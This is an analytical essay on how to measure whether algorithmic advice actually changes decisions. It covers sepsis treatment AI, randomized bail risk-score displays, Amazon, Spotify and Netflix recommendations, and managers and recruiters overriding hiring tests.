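In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) answered similar criticism from a group led by Jeter. They argued that the never-treat result doesn't apply to their system, which recommends more vasopressors than doctors give and so can't be favouring untreated patients. They added that it mostly chooses among common treatments, since more than 5% of clinicians had taken the recommended action in 513 of the 750 patient states it distinguishes.

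This defence shows that the AI Clinician isn't effectively the never-treat policy, but not that patients whose treatment matched its recommendations were otherwise similar to the rest. Komorowski and colleagues stressed that they had evaluated the system only on past records and that it was far from ready for clinical use.

The researchers have since moved towards testing the system with doctors. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for a silent deployment, in which off-duty doctors reviewed the system's output. A follow-up study planned to run it at the bedside in four intensive care units. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, doctors were to say whether each suggested dose seemed appropriate and whether they would change their prescription because of it. Those answers could identify cases in which the recommendation changed a doctor's decision,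 at least by the doctors' own account, which the 2018 records could not do. But AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry retrieved in June 2026, lists the study's status as unknown, with no update since February 2023.

### Scoring the overrides themselves

A hospital can also judge overrides one at a time, by asking experts whether the clinician's choice was better than the recommended one. If the experts know what happened to the patient, hindsight may sway them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) avoided this by having five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment for six complex written cases before any participant saw the cases. The ratings also covered treatments that nobody chose, which would have no outcomes in clinical records.

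The researchers then gave the cases to 228 US critical care physicians, with advice from an AI system that was often wrong on cases like these. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%.

When a physician followed the recommendation, her choice and the advice were equally good, so the whole 24.5-point difference must come from decisions that overrode it. In those decisions, about 73% of the total, the physicians' choices were optimal roughly 33 percentage points more often than the recommendations they rejected.

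That is a good record for overriding, but the researchers picked these cases for their difficulty. Across 6,928 past patients, they estimated that the same system's recommendations would lead to better results than the doctors' actual decisions, though this estimate relied on a form of importance sampling. The experts may also share other physicians' habits, which would make an unfamiliar recommendation look worse than it is. Good overrides also don't prove that the advice helped. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time with the advice and 47.1% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

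Physicians who departed from the recommendation often chose a treatment close to it. The possible treatments formed a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a square next to the recommended one in 38.8% of decisions, compared with 25.5% without advice, although this increase could be due to chance. With poor advice, these neighbouring choices were optimal far more often than choices further away. A hospital log that records only "accepted" or "overridden" would count these neighbouring choices as overrides, even where the recommendation had led the physician to a better plan.

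### Disagreements that deserve a trial

Clinical records are much more useful for finding where people and a system disagree than for determining who is right. In its test data, the AI Clinician would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, while patients received them 17% of the time. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that also favored more vasopressor use than doctors did. Both systems learned from observational records and may share the same confounding, so their agreement is weak evidence that more vasopressors would help. But it gives researchers a specific question that they could test without deploying either system.

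Wide disagreement among doctors is another useful sign, because a trial can then compare treatments that many of them already consider reasonable. In the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians without advice chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 possible ones. Gottesman and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating only decisions that doctors have made often enough to provide data.

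In the TREWS records, clinicians had already ordered a blood culture before the alert for 63% of the septic patients. The alert had more opportunity to speed up recognition among the other 37%, about 2,550 people, which suggests that a trial should concentrate on such patients. Reporting their results separately would make the trial less likely to miss a benefit confined to them.

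## Recommendations that match what the person would have done anyway

Researchers often treat adherence as a measure of influence, although adherence includes decisions that the advice didn't change. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies of advice between people typically measure reliance as "advice acceptance", and research on AI advice has adopted the same framework.

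In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues could measure how much of this acceptance the advice caused, because they randomly chose the bail hearings at which the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation. The assessment recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases.

| Judge's decision | Recommendation | Hidden (943 cases) | Shown (948 cases) |
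|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when it was shown and 69.9% when it was hidden, so showing it accounts for only 5.6 points of the agreement (standard error 2.0). An auditor who had only the last column would report the full 75.5% as adherence. Much of the agreement could arise even if judges and the tool assessed defendants differently, because both favoured signature bonds. If judges had given signature bonds at random, at their usual rate, they would have matched the hidden recommendation about 57% of the time.

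Advice that people follow more often can also have less influence on their decisions. Judges who saw advice to give a signature bond followed it in 89% of cases, compared with 52% for advice to set cash bail. Yet showing the advice raised agreement by only 3.4 percentage points for signature bonds, compared with 8.3 for cash bail, although the difference between these increases could be due to chance.

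The 5.6 points are the share of cases in which the advice persuaded the judge minus the share in which the judge reacted against it. If no judge reacted against the advice, it persuaded judges in 5.6% of cases. But the table would look the same if it persuaded them in 15.6% of cases and they reacted against it in 10%. The highest possible shares are 30.1% and 24.5%, but then every override would have to be a reaction against the advice, which is hard to believe.

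### Hiding the advice at random

The Dane County comparison is a silent deployment in a randomized group, which is the most reliable way to learn what people would decide without advice. But as in the thousand-patient example, it can't identify the individual cases in which the advice changed the decision. It also takes many cases to get a precise estimate. Even with 1,891, the 95% confidence interval for the change in agreement runs from about 1.7 to 9.5 points.

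A judge who sees the tool's score at half her hearings can learn to predict roughly what it would be at the others. If she uses those predictions in her decisions, she agrees with the tool more often even when its score is hidden, and the trial understates the tool's influence.

### Asking for a decision before and after

In a decide-then-see design, people give an answer, see the advice and then give a final answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this procedure, which psychologists call the Judge-Advisor System, and records people's confidence before and after the advice. The definition of reliance in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that researchers know what the person predicted before she saw the AI's recommendation. The design is also common in medicine. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical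 studies of this kind, including one in which 12 radiologists classified 120 knee lesions.

Unlike a randomized comparison, this design shows which decisions changed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the cases in which exactly one of the first answer and the advice is right:

| | Person switches | Person keeps first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong | correct AI reliance | incorrect self-reliance |
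| Advice wrong, first answer right | over-reliance | correct self-reliance |

The table omits cases where the person's first answer already matches the AI's advice, because nobody can infer reliance from them. These cases are usually the majority. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects ranging from skin cancer to deepfakes, and found that people and the AI disagreed in about 33% of cases. When they disagreed, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They therefore switched to the AI's answer in only about 10% of all cases, but their final answers would match the AI's in about 77%, assuming that nobody abandoned an answer the AI shared.

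Only five of the ten datasets recorded the same people deciding the same cases with and without advice. For the other five, Berger and colleagues had to infer what people would have answered without advice.

The main weakness of the design is that people may stick to an answer because they have already given it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's assessments along with the X-ray, while the rest had to record a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less, whether or not it was right, and rarely revised a diagnosis when the AI disagreed.

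A low switching rate may therefore understate how much the same advice would influence people who saw it immediately, as they do with many tools. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the first answers of one group with the final answers of another group that sees the advice from the start. The experiment by Fogliato and colleagues has the data for this comparison, because some of the radiologists made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's assessments.

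First answers can also make the advice look more influential than it is. People who know that advice is coming may put less thought into their first answer, and some would have changed their minds on a second look without the advice. Researchers could measure the effect of the second look with a control group that answers twice without advice.

### Predicting the unaided decision

A researcher who has no group that worked without the AI's recommendation, and no record of what people decided before seeing it, can try to predict what each person would have decided without it. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) similarly fits a model of how people make decisions and treats the AI's influence as a change to that model. A court could train a model on hearings from before it adopted a risk score, use it to predict each judge's later decisions, and count the actual decisions that were closer to the score's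 advice than predicted.

But a model that predicts what the judge would have decided without the score leaves out her private information, such as a promise from the defendant's sister to drive him to court. Because it omits the promise, the model might predict that the judge would detain him. If the score advises release and the judge releases him because of the promise, the analyst will wrongly conclude that the score changed her decision.

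Prediction errors can easily be larger than the effect of the advice. Suppose a model predicts 85% of unaided decisions correctly. Then 15% of decisions would differ from its predictions even if no judge saw the advice, which is almost three times the 5.6-point change in Dane County. The analyst could measure this error by running the model on randomly chosen hearings without advice, but comparing those hearings with advised ones would reveal the overall effect without a model. Judges' habits and the law also change, so a model based on old hearings may predict new decisions poorly.

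### Clicks on Amazon's recommendations

Online shops have the same problem on a much larger scale. Someone looking at gloves on Amazon may click on a recommended hat that she would have searched for anyway. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) made an early large-scale estimate of how many clicks are of this kind. They call these clicks "convenience clicks" and use "causal clicks" for those that would not have happened without the recommendation.

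They had nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people, with 23 million visits to Amazon's product pages, and searched them for shocks in traffic. A product had a shock if its visits in one day were at least five times both their usual level and the previous day's total. The extra visitors also see the recommendations on the page, so the analyst can count how many more clicks those recommendations receive.

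The extra clicks could still come from interest the visitors already had. For example, when the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television, viewers may have become curious about his older books too. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the shocks, over 4,000 in all, during which direct visits to the recommended products, such as visits through search, stayed fairly steady.

Suppose a page normally gets 100 visits and 12 clicks on its recommendations each day, and a shock brings 1,000 more visits and 30 more clicks. The causal click rate is 30 ÷ 1,000, or 3%. At that rate, the 100 visits on a normal day produce 3 causal clicks, which is 25% of the 12 clicks. The example is invented, but Sharma and colleagues also estimated a causal click rate of about 3% and concluded that about a quarter of clicks on recommendations were causal.

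About 30% of visits to product pages in these records came through recommendations, but by this estimate recommendations caused only about 8% of visits. Sharma and colleagues note that this resembles the result of a 2012 experiment on a Latin American shopping site. Researchers randomly assigned 600,000 users to see recommendations or not, and found that recommendations raised page views by 5% to 9%.

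The estimate assumes that visitors during a shock respond to recommendations as ordinary visitors do. People who arrive to see a particular book may be less inclined to browse, in which case recommendations cause more of the ordinary clicks than the estimate suggests. Requiring steady direct traffic also favoured pages with less interesting recommendations, which lowers the estimate. But Sharma and colleagues expect that people would search harder if all recommendations disappeared, so the effect of the whole system could be smaller than 8%. "About a quarter" is a fair summary, but the paper's claim that "at least 75%" of the clicks would have happened anyway is too confident.

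*Split-door criterion* (2016) presents a later method, also applied to Amazon, that selects parts of the data in which direct visits show no sign of shared demand. It assumes that everything that leads people to click on a recommended product also affects direct visits to it. This assumption would fail if some kinds of interest led people to click on the recommendation but never to search for the product, and the earlier method's estimates would also be wrong.

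### Streaming services and the change a recommendation causes

Companies can avoid relying on such accidents by withholding recommendations from a small random group, known as a holdback. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) used holdback data from Spotify to find listeners who would play an item anyway. A system trained only to maximize plays favours these listeners because they are the easiest to predict.

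The researchers' model estimates the chance that someone plays an item with the recommendation and the chance without it. They couldn't subtract one from the other because Spotify counted plays within minutes or hours of a recommendation, but within two days when it withheld one. Instead, they recommended an item only when the chance of a play was high with the recommendation and low without it.

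In a test on millions of users, this rule reduced the number of recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content changed by −0.37% (95% confidence interval −0.86 to 0.21), so the missing recommendations had added little or nothing. The researchers chose the cut-off for "likely to play it anyway", and some users below it would still have played the content. The test therefore doesn't support Vlontzos and colleagues' inference that the other 93% of recommendations were incremental, meaning that those users would not have found the content otherwise. The 7% doesn't contradict the Amazon estimate, because it is a share of all recommendations shown, including those that nobody played, while the Amazon figure is a share of clicks.

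*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) models the choices of two million US Netflix users. It compares the chance that a user watches a title Netflix has recommended to her with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. It attributes 51.3% of the gap to selection, since the first user was already more likely to watch that title. A further 6.8% is the boost a recommendation would give with any user, and the remaining 41.9% is the extra boost from choosing users who respond more strongly.

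About half of the gap would therefore exist without the recommendation. This result depends on predicted choices, but researchers can have the same data that Netflix's algorithm uses to decide whom to show a title, whereas a judge may rely on something that nobody recorded. The researchers also ran a randomized experiment that made some categories of titles more or less prominent. Their model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with the experimental estimates. All six researchers had worked for Netflix as employees or contractors, and five held a financial stake in it.

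The value of a recommendation also depends on what would replace it. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes a method for Netflix that simulates replacing a title with the system's second choice. By this measure, a popular title adds little if people would have enjoyed the replacement just as much.

### Speed, confidence and legal cover

A tool that never changes a decision could still be useful. A doctor might decide faster with it, feel surer of her diagnosis, or have a better defence if a patient sues. An adherence rate doesn't measure these benefits, but other methods can.

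To measure speed, a hospital could randomly choose when to show the advice and compare how long doctors take to reach a final decision, including time spent checking the advice. Asking doctors whether they feel faster isn't enough. In the X-ray experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's assessments immediately felt more sped up by them than radiologists who made their own diagnosis first, but Fogliato and colleagues found that both groups took about the same time.

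The number of cases each doctor handles can also be misleading. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with 84% of its positive results and 97% of its negative ones. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, which the researchers take as a sign of better workflow. But diagnostic speed stayed the same, and the total number of scans rose by only 16%. If these figures cover the same scans, fewer radiologists must have been reading them each month, and the hospitals may have reorganized the work for reasons unrelated to the AI.

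Extra confidence is helpful only if it is justified. Suppose a doctor and an AI each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68% of questions, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree but are still right only 80% of the time. To tell these situations apart, researchers could show the advice to some doctors at random, ask all the doctors how sure they are, and compare their confidence with how often they are right. They could also count how many second opinions and extra tests the doctors request.

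Agreement between a person and an AI is better evidence when the person hasn't seen the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues used their datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI decide separately and a second person breaks any tie. The procedure was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, although it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The AI doesn't influence either person's judgment, but its agreement with the first person settles most cases.

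Legal cover is harder to measure because lawsuits are rare and slow. Researchers could give mock jurors the same case of a patient who came to harm, and vary only whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. They could also compare complaints after hearings or consultations where the advice was shown with complaints after those where it was hidden. But legal cover may harm patients. A doctor who is protected if she follows the advice, and may be blamed if she overrides it, has a reason to follow advice she thinks is wrong. A hospital that counts legal cover as a benefit should therefore check whether doctors also follow more of the tool's bad advice.

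## Managers who overruled hiring tests

The sepsis studies compared cases where clinicians followed the advice with cases where they didn't, but the patients in the two groups differed. Another approach is to compare people who often override advice with colleagues who rarely do. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) does this for managers at 15 firms that had adopted a job test. The working paper (2015, revised September 2017) gives the details.

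The firms were filling low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry, exam marking or call-centre work. Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes on an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm turned the answers into a score: green for high potential (48% of applicants), yellow for moderate (32%) and red for low (20%). Managers saw the score but could hire whomever they preferred. They generally didn't supervise the workers they recruited. The records from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

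The main outcome was how long each worker stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days. The firms had paid for several weeks of training, so early departures were expensive.

### Introducing the test

The firms introduced the test in different locations at different times. Hoffman and colleagues compared workers hired at the same location before and after the test was introduced, and used the other locations to adjust for changes over time. After also adjusting for local unemployment and each location's own trend, they found that workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer (0.23 log points), with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 43%.

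The estimate depends on how the analysis treats the 21% of workers who still had their jobs when the data ended. The main method counts their recorded tenure as a minimum. Leaving these workers out gives an estimated gain of about 14%, similar to the figure in an early draft.

Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, had already studied a job test in retail. Hoffman and colleagues describe that study as the first by economists to estimate how job testing affects workers' performance. Autor and Scarborough found that completed jobs lasted about 12% longer with the test, and that it didn't seem to change the racial mix of the people hired.

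Both studies estimate the effect of introducing a test while managers remain free to ignore it. This is close to a display effect, but the order in which locations got the test was not random. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that locations with unusually short or falling tenures adopted it earlier, which is reassuring.

The test could also have lengthened tenure without influencing any manager. The questionnaire began by describing the job and asking applicants whether it would suit them. Some may have dropped out at that point, and others may have started work with more realistic expectations. A firm could have separated this from the effect of the score by giving applicants the test for a few months without showing managers the results.

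### Counting overrides

Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a manager hires someone with a lower score while leaving someone with a higher score unhired. For each manager, location and month, they calculated

exception rate = (yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × greens and yellows not hired) ÷ largest possible total

Suppose three greens, two yellows and one red apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow was hired ahead of two greens, which makes two order violations. The manager would have made the most violations by hiring the red and one yellow. That would make seven violations, four from hiring the red ahead of three greens and the other yellow, and three from hiring the yellow ahead of three greens. Her exception rate is therefore 2 ÷ 7, or 29%.

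| People hired | Order violations | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two greens | 0 | 0% |
| One green, one yellow | 2 | 29% |
| One green, one red | 4 | 57% |
| Two yellows | 6 | 86% |
| One yellow, one red | 7 | 100% |

Real pools were much bigger, averaging 260 applicants, of whom managers hired about 19%. The exception rate averaged 22%, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points across managers.

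In the small example, a manager who picked two applicants at random would have an average exception rate of 42%. In the real data, 86% of hires came from pools with fewer violations than random hiring would produce, so managers mostly favored applicants the test rated higher. But like an adherence rate, the exception rate doesn't show how often the score changed a manager's choice.

### Better information or worse judgment

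Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Comparing managers at the same location, Hoffman and colleagues found that an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 7% shorter tenure, or 6% after they controlled for local labour markets and the make-up of each applicant pool. The second estimate is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 11%.

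The result also depends somewhat on how the researchers count exceptions. With full controls, two of the three other measures they tried gave similar results. For the third, they gave two points for each green hire and one for each yellow, then compared the total with the score expected from random hiring. On that measure, a one-standard-deviation increase in exceptions was associated with only 1.5% shorter tenure, which could easily be due to chance.

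The researchers used a model to interpret the finding. In the model, a manager sees each applicant's score and also has private information, such as an impression from an interview. She chooses people to maximize

U = (1 − k)a + kb

Here a is the worker's value to the firm and b is anything else that attracts the manager. She might like people who share her hobbies, or put too much trust in a confident handshake. The number k, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to b. The researchers call k "bias", but it also covers honest mistakes.

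Private information and bias both lead managers to make more exceptions. A manager with better information more often finds a yellow applicant worth hiring ahead of a green one, and a manager with a higher k more often hires a yellow applicant for reasons unrelated to the job. But better information improves the quality of hires if k is zero, while a higher k lowers it at any given level of information.

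According to the model, if one manager makes more exceptions than another and has no bias, she must have better information, so her hires should be better. If they are worse, she must have some bias or be making mistakes. She may still know useful things that the test doesn't measure, but her bias or mistakes outweigh any advantage this gives her over the other manager.

### Workers whom managers passed over

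That argument relies on comparing managers with one another. Hoffman and colleagues also compared individual workers, using the timing of hires. Sometimes a manager hired a yellow while a green was available, then hired the green in a later month. If the manager had good reasons for choosing the yellow first, the yellow should have stayed longer. Instead, the greens stayed about 4% longer, although this estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small difference in the other direction. The evidence is clearer when managers hired reds first. Greens who were passed over and later hired stayed roughly 14% longer than those reds, and yellows roughly 12% longer.

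This comes closest to testing the overrides, but it covers only passed-over applicants who were hired later. The manager may have hired them because she had noticed something good about them, which would make them better than the typical applicant she passed over. People still available a month later may also have been keener on the job or had fewer alternatives, though the researchers found no relation between such delays and workers' quality, which makes this second explanation less likely. Nobody can know how long the green applicants whom the firms never hired would have stayed, which is the selective labels problem again.

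Measuring tenure also favours the test, because the developer designed the test largely to predict who would leave. Managers might have chosen people who would leave sooner but work faster. To check, the researchers used output per hour, such as calls handled or exams marked, which they had for about a quarter of hires. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks per hour, compared with an average of 8.4. The difference could be due to chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 0.08 tasks per hour.

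So managers don't seem to have traded tenure for faster work. They may still have wanted something else, such as accuracy or filling places quickly. The test's developer told the researchers that recruiters usually had targets for how many people would start on a given date. A yellow applicant who can start on Monday may be the right choice for meeting such a target, even if a green applicant who has to give a month's notice would stay longer.

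### Job offers that nobody recorded

The researchers saw who applied and who started work, but not who received an offer. If a manager offers a job to a green applicant, who declines, and then hires a yellow one, the records show an exception even though the manager followed the test. Where green applicants have many other options, these false exceptions would be common and workers would also leave sooner. Exceptions would then be associated with shorter stays even if managers had not used bad judgment.

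Comparing managers at the same location removes much of this problem. The result also held when Hoffman and colleagues used only pools with at least as many greens as jobs, which account for 84% of hires. In these pools, a manager who always followed the test would have to hire a yellow only if many greens turned her down.

But a manager could still cause false exceptions herself. Suppose she takes weeks to return calls, so the best greens find other jobs and the people she does hire start work annoyed with the company. She would have a high exception rate and short tenures without rejecting a single green.

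The firms didn't assign managers to applicants at random either. Each manager hired from 18 pools on average, so a few unusually weak groups of greens shouldn't matter much, but lasting differences could. For example, if one manager always recruits for the night shift, her greens may be harder to attract and all her workers may be more likely to quit.

### Would fewer overrides help?

Even if frequent overriding causes worse hires, firms shouldn't necessarily forbid it. Suppose two managers, Novak and Reyes, each hire 100 people, who would stay for an average of 100 days if the managers always followed the test. Each manager spots ten yellows who will stay 30 days longer than the greens they replace. Novak makes only those ten exceptions, and her hires stay for 103 days on average. Reyes makes the same ten and another 20 on gut feeling, choosing yellows who stay 5 days less than the greens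 they replace, so his average is 102.

Reyes overrides three times as often as Novak and gets worse results, but a ban on overrides would lower both averages to 100. A limit of ten overrides would help Reyes only if the 20 he dropped were, on balance, making his results worse.

In the model, a firm does better without managers' discretion if their bias is large or their private information is poor, and worse if they are well informed and only slightly biased. More exceptions are associated with shorter tenure, which shows that some bias or error exists, but not whether there is enough to justify banning exceptions.

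The November 2015 abstract, quoted in Club Troppo's *Another one for the robots* (2015), suggested that firms could improve worker quality by limiting managers' discretion. The published abstract draws a more cautious conclusion, that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes and not only because they know more. The paper adds that limiting discretion could demoralize managers, and that managers' private information may be more valuable in skilled jobs.

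Introducing the test lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points at locations with an average exception rate. The gain was 0.14 log points smaller for each standard deviation above that average, which leaves about 10% at a location one standard deviation above. We would expect this pattern if overrides wasted part of the test's value. But locations where managers override often may differ in other ways, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers used one of their alternative measures with full controls. To learn what banning overrides would do, a firm would have to choose at random which managers could override the test.

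### Interviews for candidates whom recruiters rejected

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) describes a field experiment that partly overcomes the selective labels problem. A large company trained an algorithm on past applications to predict which candidates would receive a job offer. Over about a year, the company ran the algorithm on roughly 40,000 applications for software engineering jobs. The algorithm gave about 800 applicants at least a 10% chance of an offer.

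Each of the 800 was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to a guaranteed interview or to the company's recruiters, who decided as usual without knowing what the algorithm had recommended. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

Recruiters chose about 50% of the second group for interview. In the first group, about 80% had interviews, and most of the others had withdrawn. The coin flip therefore added interviews for about 30% of candidates, whom the algorithm liked and the recruiters would have rejected. Cowgill calculated how well these extra candidates did with the same kind of ratio as in the thousand-patient example:

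success rate of the extra candidates = difference in offers ÷ difference in interviews

If each group had 400 people, the coin flip would add 120 interviews. Cowgill reports that 37% of the extra candidates passed and received an offer, which would be about 44 more offers.

This measures the effect of following the recommendation when a recruiter would have decided against it. A trial that only showed recruiters the recommendation couldn't measure this effect for candidates they would still have rejected. The result applies only to the 2% of applicants the algorithm rated highest, so it is weak evidence about recruiters' other rejections.

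According to the paper's introduction, the extra candidates were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and more productive once hired. These results would be striking, because one would expect the candidates chosen by both to be the strongest. But the draft leaves blank some of the comparisons behind these results, so they warrant more caution than the 37% figure.

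In the same experiment, after the coin flip had guaranteed a candidate an interview, the company told recruiters that the algorithm had recommended the candidate and asked whether they agreed. They agreed in 85% of cases, excluding candidates who had withdrawn. Recruiters who didn't know about the recommendation chose 60% of similar candidates. Cowgill infers that recruiters had little faith in their own judgment. However, their answers couldn't affect whether the interview went ahead, and they might have deferred less often if the decision had still been theirs.

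### Recent experiments with AI assessments

Several newer field experiments involve both AI and human recruiters, but they address different questions. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test. The AI changed what recruiters learned about applicants but didn't recommend anyone, so the experiment measures the effect of changing the interviewer and can't show whether recruiters were right to override advice.

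According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than human ones, and 18% more people started work. Retention after 30 days was 17% higher "among all applicants". If the retention figure counts everyone who applied, it rose almost entirely because more people started work, and those who started were about as likely to stay 30 days whether an AI or a person interviewed them.

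Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score the same recorded interviews for technology jobs. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting applicants' success a year later, measured by whether they had found work and how senior it was. The study compares the accuracy of two sets of predictions, and the recruiters had no AI advice to follow or override.

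This design let the researchers look up applicants' careers on LinkedIn whether or not a particular employer had hired them. But most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool, so its scores might predict who finds a job partly because other employers rely on them.

In an earlier field experiment, Avery and others found that showing evaluators the AI's scores closed a gender gap in their assessments that had disadvantaged women. This was an effect of displaying the advice on assessments, not on the chosen applicants' later performance. Ali (2026) registered a trial in August 2026, *AI Integration in Hiring*, that could measure both effects. An AI tool will assess some applicants' CVs before recruiters make the final review, and the researchers plan to study selection decisions and employees' quality.

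Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) ran the experiment that bears most directly on removing discretion, reported in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*. They added GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, to an organization's process for recruiting teachers. The trial's registration, *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes four randomly assigned groups of applications. Human evaluators scored the first group alone, the second after seeing the AI's score, and the third after seeing its score and reasons. In the fourth group, only the AI's score counted.

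Full automation raised the hiring success rate by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, which implies a rise from roughly 15% to 26%. Showing evaluators the AI's assessment produced no improvement. Awuah and colleagues explain in a later abstract that evaluators systematically disregarded the advice because they thought the AI couldn't tell which signals of teacher quality mattered. Dell'Acqua raises the opposite concern in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, that recruiters may stop thinking for themselves when an AI seems very good.

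Comparing the assisted groups with the human-only group gives the display effect, which was about zero. Comparing the automated group with the human-only group gives the effect of letting the AI's scores decide every case. Evaluators had ignored advice that would have improved their results, but an analyst who had only the first comparison might have concluded that the advice was worthless.

The difference between the automated and assisted groups is the effect of removing the evaluators' discretion, which couldn't be estimated from the job-test records. Removing it helped here, but success meant doing well in the later stages of hiring, and applicants who do well there may not turn out to be good teachers.

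## Bail judges who overrode a risk score

Hoffman and colleagues showed that managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, but not what would have happened if managers had always followed the test. Angelova and colleagues attempt that harder comparison for bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. They give the details in a 2023 working paper. The shares of judges who did better and worse than the algorithm are the same in the abstract of the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

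The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest. Defendants with a new-arrest score of 6 got a recommendation to detain, and everyone else got a recommendation to release, sometimes with regular check-ins. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

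The judges usually decided from the report, before a video hearing that generally lasted less than five minutes. The extra information they had was therefore mostly material in the report that the algorithm did not use, such as a description of the charges, whether the defendant had a telephone, and warnings from a pretrial officer.

### Telling leniency from skill

Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 85% of defendants and a judge prefers to release 75%, so she overrides some of its recommendations to release. If she detains the people with the highest scores, she agrees with the algorithm about who is riskier but tolerates less risk. The defendants she releases will also behave better than the algorithm's larger group would, but only because she released fewer people.

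Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate:

cost of discretion = misconduct rate among defendants the judge released − misconduct rate if she had released the same number, lowest scores first

Misconduct means a missed hearing or a new arrest before the case ends. The cost is zero for a judge who is merely stricter or more lenient than the algorithm. It is positive if she ranks defendants less accurately than the algorithm, and negative if more accurately.

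The comparison at equal release rates builds on *The Selective Labels Problem* and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 paper by Jon Kleinberg and others. Kleinberg's group found that an algorithm could do much better than bail judges working alone, but the judges here already had an algorithm's advice.

### Estimating how detained defendants would have behaved

Because of selective labels, court records contain the judge's misconduct rate but not the algorithm's, which would also cover some people whom she detained.

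The researchers use the court's rota to solve this problem. The court runs day and night, and defendants arrested at the same time and place get whichever judge is on duty. Each judge therefore sees similar defendants on average, so the behaviour of people released by lenient judges shows how some of those detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

In an invented example, Judge Stone hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants, of whom 120 (15%) commit misconduct. At her release rate, the algorithm would release the 800 with the lowest scores. Stone releases 680 of those and 120 others with higher scores. Two colleagues, Park and Ruiz, each see 800 similar low-scoring defendants.

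| Judge | Low-scoring defendants released | Misconduct among them |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | 85% | 11.5% |
| Park | 90% | 12.0% |
| Ruiz | 95% | 12.5% |
| Line extended to everyone | 100% | 13.0% |

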